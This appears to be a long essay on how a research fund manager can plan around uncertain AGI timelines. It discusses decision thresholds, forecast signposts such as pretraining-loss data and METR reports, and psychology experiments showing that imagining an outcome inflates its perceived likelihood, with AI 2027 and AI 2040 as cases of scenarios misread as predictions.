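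A reversible step can be better than either carrying on or committing fully. Suppose ending the doctoral scheme would gain 3 points if AGI comes early and lose 6 if it doesn't. Suspending it for a year would gain 2 points if AGI comes early and lose only 1.5 if it doesn't, because the fund could restart the scheme. The trustees should continue the scheme if the chance of early AGI is below 43%, suspend it between 43% and 82%, and end it only above 82%.

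Flexibility also has drawbacks. A grantee won't hire staff for an 18-month project if the fund can cancel it in any quarter, and an ally who knows that the fund may leave will probably contribute less. The trustees should keep the overall plan open to change, but honour individual grants once they have signed them.

### The danger of gambling on a date

A 2022 forum post on how AGI timelines should affect AI governance argued that people who expect AGI before 2030 should tolerate a wider spread of good and bad outcomes. They have less time to explore and can't wait for slower, safer strategies to work. For example, a funder might back a much-needed organisation whose founders are good but not ideal, instead of waiting two years for better ones.

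One commenter was extremely worried by this advice. The commenter thought such gambles tend to look good only to people who treat a timeline as a single date or a very narrow range of dates, and that anyone with a broader probability distribution should usually find that the gain if AI moves quickly is smaller than the expected loss if it doesn't.

Suppose the fund is considering a public ultimatum to the companies that give its grantees access. If AGI is near, the ultimatum might force quick reforms, and the manager scores it at +10. If AGI is further off, the fund loses access for years, and she scores it at −6. A planner who assumes AGI is near counts only the +10. With a 25% probability that AGI is near, the expected score is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 6, or −2. The ultimatum breaks even when that probability is 37.5%.

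The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, which is the tendency for a harmful action to go ahead when any one of many people can take it alone. If ten organisations are considering the same ultimatum, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to send it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

The post's author agreed that large funders should spread their money across different possible dates for AGI, but thought that individuals and small organisations can't plan for a whole distribution of dates and should choose a year by which to solve their part of the problem. The author also thought that people in AI governance were generally too cautious. Each side is right about some gambles. If the imperfect founders fail, the funder loses a grant and can stop funding them. But an ultimatum can damage other people's work, and the fund can't undo that damage if the date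 turns out to be wrong.

### Work that helps at any date

A campaigner for a pause in AI development argued in April 2025 that people should choose work that is useful on any AGI timeline. The campaigner had seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. The replacement was usually worse, and may not have achieved more even in the time available.

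A training programme for inspectors might do 2 units of good in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 5 in 2029. Its director could instead close it at the start of 2027 and spend six months finding a faster project that does 3 units a year. By the end of 2028 the original programme would have done 5 units of good and the replacement 4.5. Closing the programme would be a mistake even if AGI arrived in December 2028, and a bigger mistake if AGI came later.

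The campaigner's example was a pause, which people can ask for without knowing exactly how capable AI has become. They don't seem to need that knowledge to judge whether a pause would help, but campaigning for one takes time. If a campaign needs three years to win over a legislature, its value depends heavily on whether AGI is one year away or ten.

A reader of the essay agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but strongly disagreed that they should pay less attention to forecasts. The reader argued that planning around a distribution of dates leads to more robust actions, that better estimates of when the most important decisions will come would be very useful, and that forecasts have made people in government take AGI more seriously. Planning around a distribution is the better general rule, because a planner needs dates to find out which actions work whenever AGI arrives,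 and few actions work equally well at every date.

### Forecasts as signposts

A small organisation could use the published forecasts of specialists as a signpost. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median AGI dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of that scenario's authors, up to January 2026. In April, AI Futures Project reported that their medians had moved about a year and a half earlier:

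| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Time left | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 years | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 years | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 years | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 years | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 years | About mid-2033 |

(When a forecast gives only a year, the time left is counted to the middle of that year.) In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of this kind of AGI before 2028, which would put the median at around the end of 2027, about 1.1 years after the forecast.

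The dates moved for identifiable reasons. In 2025 Lifland corrected errors in the group's model, and Kokotajlo saw progress fall behind the scenario. In early 2026 new AI systems could handle longer programming tasks than the authors had expected, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic.

Anyone who uses these forecasts has to keep track of which milestone each one refers to. In an interview recorded at the end of July, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research and development. Less than three weeks later, Lifland and colleagues published a Kokotajlo median of November 2027. The second figure was for an easier milestone, AI that could replace a company's software engineers, so the 13-month difference doesn't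 measure a change in his forecast. Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the group hadn't settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown.

A forecast is also second-hand evidence. If the manager counts both METR's report and the forecast's November revision as signposts, she is largely counting the same report twice.

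She could instead track how much AI raises software engineers' productivity, as the forecasters do. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at leading companies twice as productive as normal, and that the gain above normal was doubling every five months. If that continued, they would be 3 times as productive as normal by January 2027, 5 times by June and 9 times by November, and would reach 20 times in May 2028. Kokotajlo thought that at around that point a company would rather keep the AI than the engineers. The manager could compare the latest estimate with this timetable at each review.

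Dewar and colleagues say that the main difficulty with signposts is making them unambiguous, and this one is ambiguous. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, when surveyed, estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast. With the same doubling time, the 20-fold gain is 33 months away from a starting point of 1.2 and 13 months away from a starting point of 4. The manager would have to choose one measure in advance and keep to it.

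The planner could also write her own scenario and check it against events. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo describes writing down in detail how you expect the future to go, waiting to see whether events follow that course, and adjusting the remaining dates to match their speed. As more data arrived, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace relative to *AI 2027* from 65% to about 75%, and the August estimate was 70–90%. The scenario's forecast that China would bring its AI projects together in mid-2026 had not come true, so a planner who relied on it would have had a clear warning.

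### Is pretraining loss a good signpost?

A more direct measurement became available in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that makes it a useful assistant, so a lower figure is better. The figures were published because OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI developers to use them as a basis for shared safety standards.

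*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these data for METR. The data cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss (measured as log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

This has some qualities of a good signpost, since it is a number, uses the same test each time, and measures something basic about AI progress. But it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error.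 A planner who watched only the loss would have missed that improvement.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend for loss, but not for two indices of overall capability. To explain the difference, METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that figures from different model families are hard to compare, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

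Even a real acceleration might not mean that AI is speeding up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a similar explanation for the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later.

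The manager can use these objections to choose a better signpost. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI is driving the research, it should keep falling at least as fast. So her signpost should be how fast the loss falls in 2027, rather than the break in February 2026.

She might write, "In June 2027, OpenAI's loss will still be falling by at least 0.1 a year." Suppose she gives this a 90% chance if AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance if it won't. If it happens, her credence in early AGI should rise from 25% to 50%, and if it doesn't, her credence should fall to about 5%. At 50% she would choose the mixed programme over the long project, so the signpost could change her decision. But if she thinks the loss has a 60% chance of falling that fast even without early AGI, seeing it happen would raise her credence only to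 33%, and she would still fund the long project.

She also depends on OpenAI to keep publishing its figures, and a company could stop when they become embarrassing. Dewar and colleagues warn against signposts that are open to deliberate attempts to mislead. Redactions make the evidence in METR's report on Anthropic even harder to follow from outside. The manager's test of whether AI can complete the fund's own projects is less precise, but she can run it herself.

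### How often to change the plan

Each signpost should have a date, a person who decides whether it has happened, and an action that follows. The trustees also need regular reviews, because important evidence may not match any signpost they chose. AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. Other work delayed its second update of 2026 until August, but in November the group published a new forecast five days after METR's report. The fund could also hold a review each quarter, and an extra one if something important happens in between.

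The trustees shouldn't expect every review to reduce their uncertainty. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily increase. If AGI seems to be getting further away, the probability spreads over more years.

Changing the plan for every new model would be impractical. OpenAI's 13 models in four years average about one every 16 weeks. If three leading companies each kept up that rate, a new model would appear about every five weeks, but the fund takes six weeks to sign a grant.

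Waiting too long also does harm, and Kokotajlo's medians can show how much it might do. Suppose the fund was paying for long projects in April 2025. One rule is to pay for short projects whenever the median is less than four years away, and for long ones otherwise. Under this rule, the fund would have switched to short projects that month, back to long ones in August, and to short ones again in April 2026. Another rule is to switch to short projects only when the median is less than three years away, and back to long ones only when it is more than five. Under that rule, the fund would have switched once, to short projects in November 2026.

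The rule with a gap avoids two changes of plan but moves the fund to the short projects seven months later. It is the better rule if the delay does the fund less harm than two changes would, which may well be true for a fund that has to cancel contracts and find new grantees each time. A safety team inside an AI company can move to another project in a week but might miss its only chance to fix a dangerous model, so it should react much sooner.

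The gap can differ for each decision. The trustees might pause doctoral recruitment on fairly weak evidence, since they can resume it at the next review, but wait for two independent signposts before ending the university agreement.

### Commitments that assume no date

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a certain way if AI reaches a certain capability, so it doesn't require a forecast of when that will happen. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon unless specific safeguards are in place. People who expect such a model in 2027 can agree to the same promise as people who expect it in 2040.

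A signpost leads the trustees to reconsider their plan, but a commitment is supposed to settle the response beforehand, while nobody is under pressure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses Pachocki's recent proposal for such commitments. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone. A limit would apply whether a company reached it next spring or in ten years.

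The promise depends on a good measurement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more from reinforcement learning, a later stage with its own safety problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train models, then advance quickly once they met the milestone. A company might break its promise if a competitor didn't make the same one.

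The fund still has to estimate dates when its response takes time to prepare. Suppose it promises to send trained inspectors to any company whose AI can do most of its own research, and training them takes 12 months. If that capability might appear in six months, the fund has to start training now, before the condition is met, and whether the training is worth paying for depends on how likely the capability is and when it would appear. The manager could reduce this problem by choosing an earlier trigger, such as AI doing a quarter of the research, but she would then need to estimate how long it takes to get from a quarter to most.

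## How a supposed future comes to seem likely

By now the fund manager has spent many hours assuming that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028. She has drawn up budgets for that outcome, worked back from it and chosen hedges against it. None of this is evidence about when AGI will arrive, so it shouldn't change her 25% credence. But since the 1970s psychologists have found that people who imagine or explain an outcome tend to think it more likely afterwards, even when somebody else chose the outcome.

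A small rise in the manager's credence might do no harm, but in her original table the long project is best only while her credence is below 40%. If the planning raised it from 25% to 45%, she would switch to the mixed programme and lose 1.5 points of expected value, without having learned anything new about AI.

### Experiments on imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

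In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game. However, the two groups made similar predictions of the team's record, so imagining the season didn't affect every prediction about it.

Imagining can also affect what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) studied homeowners who would soon be able to buy cable television. Some received information about its benefits, and others had to picture themselves enjoying them. When cable became available, about 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, against about 20% of those who had only received the information. This is weaker evidence about belief than about desire, because picturing cable may simply have made it more attractive.

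Trying to imagine an outcome can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about vague or internal ones, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought they were less likely to.

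This could push AGI planners towards early dates. A world where AGI arrives in 2028 has familiar companies and politicians in it, but hardly anyone can picture the world of 2045 in detail. If the manager spends an afternoon imagining each, he or she might find 2045 so hard to picture that AGI arriving then seems less plausible than before, although the difficulty of picturing a year is very little evidence of whether AGI will arrive in it.

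### How assuming something changes the evidence people see

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments and proposed a single explanation for them. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and then ask how well it accounts for what they know. In doing so, they frame the problem around that outcome, read ambiguous evidence in its favour, search for more evidence that fits, and pay less attention to the alternatives. When they then judge how likely the outcome is, they don't correct for any of this.

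Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a claim as true raises their confidence in it. Conditional planning is clearly such a task. The philosophers' distinction between accepting a claim and believing it still holds, but a person who accepts a claim even for a few hours may come to believe it slightly more.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) shows how much a supposition can change people's reading of the same data. Students received the records of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones on a test, so the records showed no relationship between taking risks and doing well. Some students then had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. The students then estimated the true correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. The first group's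 average estimate was 0.65 and the second's was −0.17, compared with 0.32 for students who explained nothing.

A second study, with 548 students, also measured memory. The students read about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, who were about to play each other. Hirt and Markman then counted the facts each student recalled that favoured one team or the other. Among students who had explained a big Medway win, 71% of these facts favoured Medway, compared with 62% among students who had explained nothing and 53% among those who had explained a big Norwood win.

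The manager could easily do the same with METR's report on Anthropic. After spending an afternoon imagining 2028, she might remember that AI progress had doubled in speed and forget that METR would not have been surprised by an increase of only 30%.

In one earlier experiment that Hirt and Markman describe, people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later. In another, participants read psychiatric case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as giving money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still came to think it more likely. Much later, Tešić and Hahn described the link between explanation and confidence as a consistent finding.

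Knowledge of the subject seems to weaken the effect somewhat. Among baseball fans who had explained one team's victory, those who knew more about baseball tended to give that team a lower chance of winning (a correlation of −0.41). AI forecasters might therefore resist the effect better than students do. But baseball fans have seen many seasons end and can compare the results with what people expected. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so expertise in AI may help forecasters less.

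### Why a detailed story can seem more likely than a bare claim

Plans need detail, and detail makes people prone to the conjunction fallacy. They often judge two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, though this can't be true. In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. When asked which statement was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller".

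Professional forecasters make the mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

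The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations. Readers given only the bare claim have to think of a cause themselves, and if they can't, the event seems unlikely. A story can therefore sometimes be informative. If the manager had never thought about AI automating AI research, a detailed scenario might show her a route to early AGI that she had missed, and she could reasonably raise her credence in that scenario. But she should then also raise her credence in the bare claim, so that it stays at least as high as her credence in the story.

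Suppose she thinks her premise, that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, is 25% likely, and she adds two details to it. The first is that AI automates nearly all programming in 2027, which she thinks is 80% likely given the premise. The second is that the leading company keeps its best system secret, which she thinks is 30% likely given the premise and the first detail. Her credence in the full story should be 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 6%. The story will probably feel more real to her than the premise did, although it is only about a quarter as likely.

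Counting cases can help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did so. The manager could likewise picture 100 possible futures, put AGI by the end of 2028 in 25 of them, and ask how many of those 25 contain each new detail.

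People who write AI scenarios know about this problem. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says the writers had to balance plausibility against detail. A specific forecast gives readers something to test but is less likely to be right than a vague one. For example, the writers chose particular goals for the story's AI systems, although Lifland recalls giving those goals only a 10% or 20% chance.

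Lifland also describes an error in the opposite direction: a writer who always picks the most likely next step will produce a story with too few surprises. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extremely surprising. In any given month it probably won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more surprises, though critics could then have pointed out how unlikely each one was.

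### Explaining a different outcome

The remedy with the best evidence is to explain how things could turn out differently. Hirt and Markman tested it in 1993 on 115 people who followed baseball. The participants read about all seven teams in a division, and most of them then had to imagine that the Montreal Expos had won it and explain why. Some of these people had to do the same for a second team before estimating the Expos' real chances:

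| Victories the participants explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining one team's victory added 23 percentage points. Explaining a second team's victory as well removed nearly all of that increase, unless the second team was the Marlins. The Marlins were new to the league, and new teams almost always do badly. People who struggled to explain how the Marlins could win apparently concluded that there was no serious alternative to the Expos.

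The second explanation also led people to think about teams they hadn't explained. Those who explained a Cardinals or Cubs victory ranked the Philadelphia Phillies about second on average, while those who explained only the Expos ranked them about third. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Each group had about 19 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) reports that a 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues found the same difference between plausible and implausible alternatives.

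In the football study, students who explained both a narrow and a convincing Medway win made balanced predictions, even though Medway won in both cases. What they remembered still favoured Medway. The manager might therefore gain something by planning for AGI in late 2027 as well as in December 2028. She would do better to suppose, as her second case, that AGI arrives after 2028, because her notes should include the evidence for that too.

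Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to reduce it. Hirt and Markman describe an earlier experiment in which telling people to be unbiased didn't make them less biased, but telling them to consider the alternatives did. In a different experiment, people judged evidence more fairly when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others.

Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people who knew how a historical conflict had ended to list ways it could have ended differently. Those who were asked for ten came to see the actual result as more inevitable, probably because they found the task difficult. Two or three well-developed alternatives are therefore better than a long list.

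The manager can turn these findings into a routine:

1. Before the exercise, write down a credence for the premise, with its definition and date.
2. Plan on the premise.
3. Spend as long planning on a plausible alternative, starting with an explanation of how it came about.
4. Write down the credence again. If it has changed, name the fact or argument that changed it. If there isn't one, go back to the first figure.
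5. Begin every conclusion with its premise.

For the third step, she might suppose that AGI hasn't arrived by 2033 because chip production fell behind and reinforcement learning stopped producing large gains. Supposing that every AI company goes bankrupt next month would be her equivalent of the Marlins, and might leave her more confident in 2028 than before.

Hirt and Markman's evidence directly supports the third step. The first and fourth steps substitute for their comparison group, since the manager can't know what she would have thought without the exercise. This substitute is imperfect because she may stick to 25% just to be consistent. A colleague who has read the same forecasts but hasn't done the planning could provide a second comparison.

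The fifth step is the easiest to skip. A trustee who finds "Don't fund doctorates" in the minutes a year later won't know that the recommendation rested on an assumption. "If AGI arrives by December 2028, new doctorates will finish too late" includes the assumption, and is still true if AGI comes in 2040.

Considering several explanations also has a drawback. Litchfield and Fan gave people a case in which employees at a chain of burger restaurants kept stealing food, and asked for either one explanation or several. Those who wrote several were more willing to put off acting while they looked for information. But having several good explanations could make people feel that they didn't need more data. A manager who has planned for both early and late AGI might likewise feel that she has covered everything and stop reading new forecasts.

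### When supposing a future improves a decision

People sometimes make worse decisions because they *don't* suppose each outcome in turn. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days:

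| What the students knew | Bought the holiday | Paid $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 31% |
| They would learn the result in two days | 32% | 61% |

Most students would buy the holiday if they passed and also if they failed, but when they didn't know the result, most chose to pay $5 to delay the decision until they did. Tversky and Shafir suggested that students who had passed wanted to celebrate, students who had failed wanted to recover, and students who didn't know had neither reason clearly in mind. Those students could have saved the $5 by supposing each result in turn, as Savage's businessman did with the election.

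Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern with a gamble that offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. After playing it once, 69% of students would play again if they had won and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% would if they didn't know the outcome. Kühberger and colleagues (2001) failed to reproduce the gamble result in a series of experiments. Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated both of the original problems with 890 people and found the effect for the holiday but no clear effect for the gamble.

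The holiday is closer to the manager's situation. Say she is considering delaying a decision about the fund's computer security until METR's next report. If she would pay for the improvements whether the report showed fast or slow progress, she should pay for them now. To find out whether she would, she has to suppose each result in turn.

There is less evidence on scenario planning, in which managers develop several possible futures before making a decision. Litchfield and Fan noted in 2007 that rigorous studies were scarce. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf compared it experimentally with more traditional planning tools and found that it improved decision quality and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

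*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis et al., 2015) reports that after transport planners considered a scenario, they thought better of investments that would be useful in it and worse of those that wouldn't. Working with several scenarios made them more likely to prefer flexible investments, but didn't consistently change their confidence. This suggests that a single AGI scenario will make a planner favour whatever suits it, as we would expect from the explanation experiments, and that the benefit of scenario planning comes from using several.

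### What AGI tabletop exercises can show

Some organisations have people act out a supposed future. In a typical tabletop exercise about AGI, one player is the US president, another runs an AI company, others represent China or the AI systems, and the group plays through several months or years of events. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes patterns that facilitators noticed across 43 sessions of a similar game, *Intelligence Rising*.

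An exercise can reveal a gap in a plan. If the player acting as president orders a company to shut down its AI and nobody at the table knows which law allows it, the group has learned something useful even if the scenario is unlikely. One session may be enough to find such a gap.

Writing a scenario can do the same. Lifland says the *AI 2027* team spent some time trying to write an ending in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes more than a few months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required implausible assumptions about international politics, and they considered this a valuable result. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny" and argues that many ambitious plans for AI turn out to be unworkable when someone thinks through how they would be carried out.

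Exercises are much worse at showing how likely something is. If 18 out of 20 sessions end in a race between the US and China, that doesn't make a race 90% likely, because all 20 started from the organisers' premise, used their rules and probably attracted similar people. Players will race if the rules reward whoever builds AGI first.

Scenario exercises also seldom have a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how they affect participants. Suppose officials give AGI by 2028 a 20% chance before a session and a 40% chance after it. The rise could come from the briefing papers, the views of the experts in the room, or simply a day spent imagining AGI. To separate these causes, the organisers could choose at random who plays, give everyone else the same papers, and ask both groups for their estimates. Half the players could start from a world where AI progress has stalled. If each half came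 to think its own scenario more likely, the organisers would know that playing had changed the estimates.

### How other people misread an assumption

Even when planners follow all these steps, other people may still repeat their premise as a prediction. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord writes that many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, although its authors intended it as an important illustrative scenario.

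Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was a "scenario forecast", in which each step was the team's best guess at what was most likely to happen next. But Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and others on the team expected later dates. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Journalists who called it a prediction were partly right, but wrong to suggest that the team was confident about the year.

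The title of AI 2027 made it easier to mistake a supposed future for a likely one. Lifland says it helped focus attention on when AGI would arrive, more than the authors had expected. They wrote two endings partly so that readers wouldn't think they were sure how events would turn out, but both endings have the same date.

When the authors published new forecasts the following winter, several newspapers reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although its article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected later dates. *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, in the trade publication eWeek, described the group as "backpedaling".

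AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027, and that several outlets had mistakenly compared the authors' old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new forecasts. In the distribution that Ord used, the most likely year was two years before the median, so a reporter who compared an old most likely year with a new median would announce a two-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed. Some outlets also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website had produced from Lifland's estimates.

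Ord warns that once a forecast names a year, most people feel entitled to complain if the event hasn't happened by then. He expects some of them to dismiss the forecasters, or everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes quietly. It would also be a mistake to conclude, if AGI does arrive in 2027, that the forecasters were sure of it in 2025.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it announced as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the US and China agree to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what the group recommends. A reader who took 2040 for the group's forecast would be badly wrong, because Kokotajlo thinks that without a slowdown even 2030 is rather late for superintelligence.

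Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. These figures let a reader accept the plan as a goal without expecting it to happen.

The clearer label seems to have helped. Axios' *First look* (2026) called *AI 2040* a "prescription", but still described the earlier work as "predicting dire outcomes". Even Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the new scenario "isn't another prediction", which implies that the first one was.

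A scenario can make assumptions that its label doesn't cover. A reader who admired *AI 2040* pointed out that it assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. Kokotajlo has since found another weakness, which is that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the US and China make their deal. He now thinks strict domestic rules would make a deal easier to reach.

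Labelling a scenario as hypothetical also doesn't fully protect its readers from coming to expect it. Participants in the psychiatric case study knew that the events they explained were hypothetical, but still came to expect them. Someone who reads *AI 2040* may likewise finish it thinking a deal between the US and China is more likely than they thought before. When the manager circulates her plan for December 2028, she should therefore put her 25% estimate next to the date and include the plan for a later AGI.
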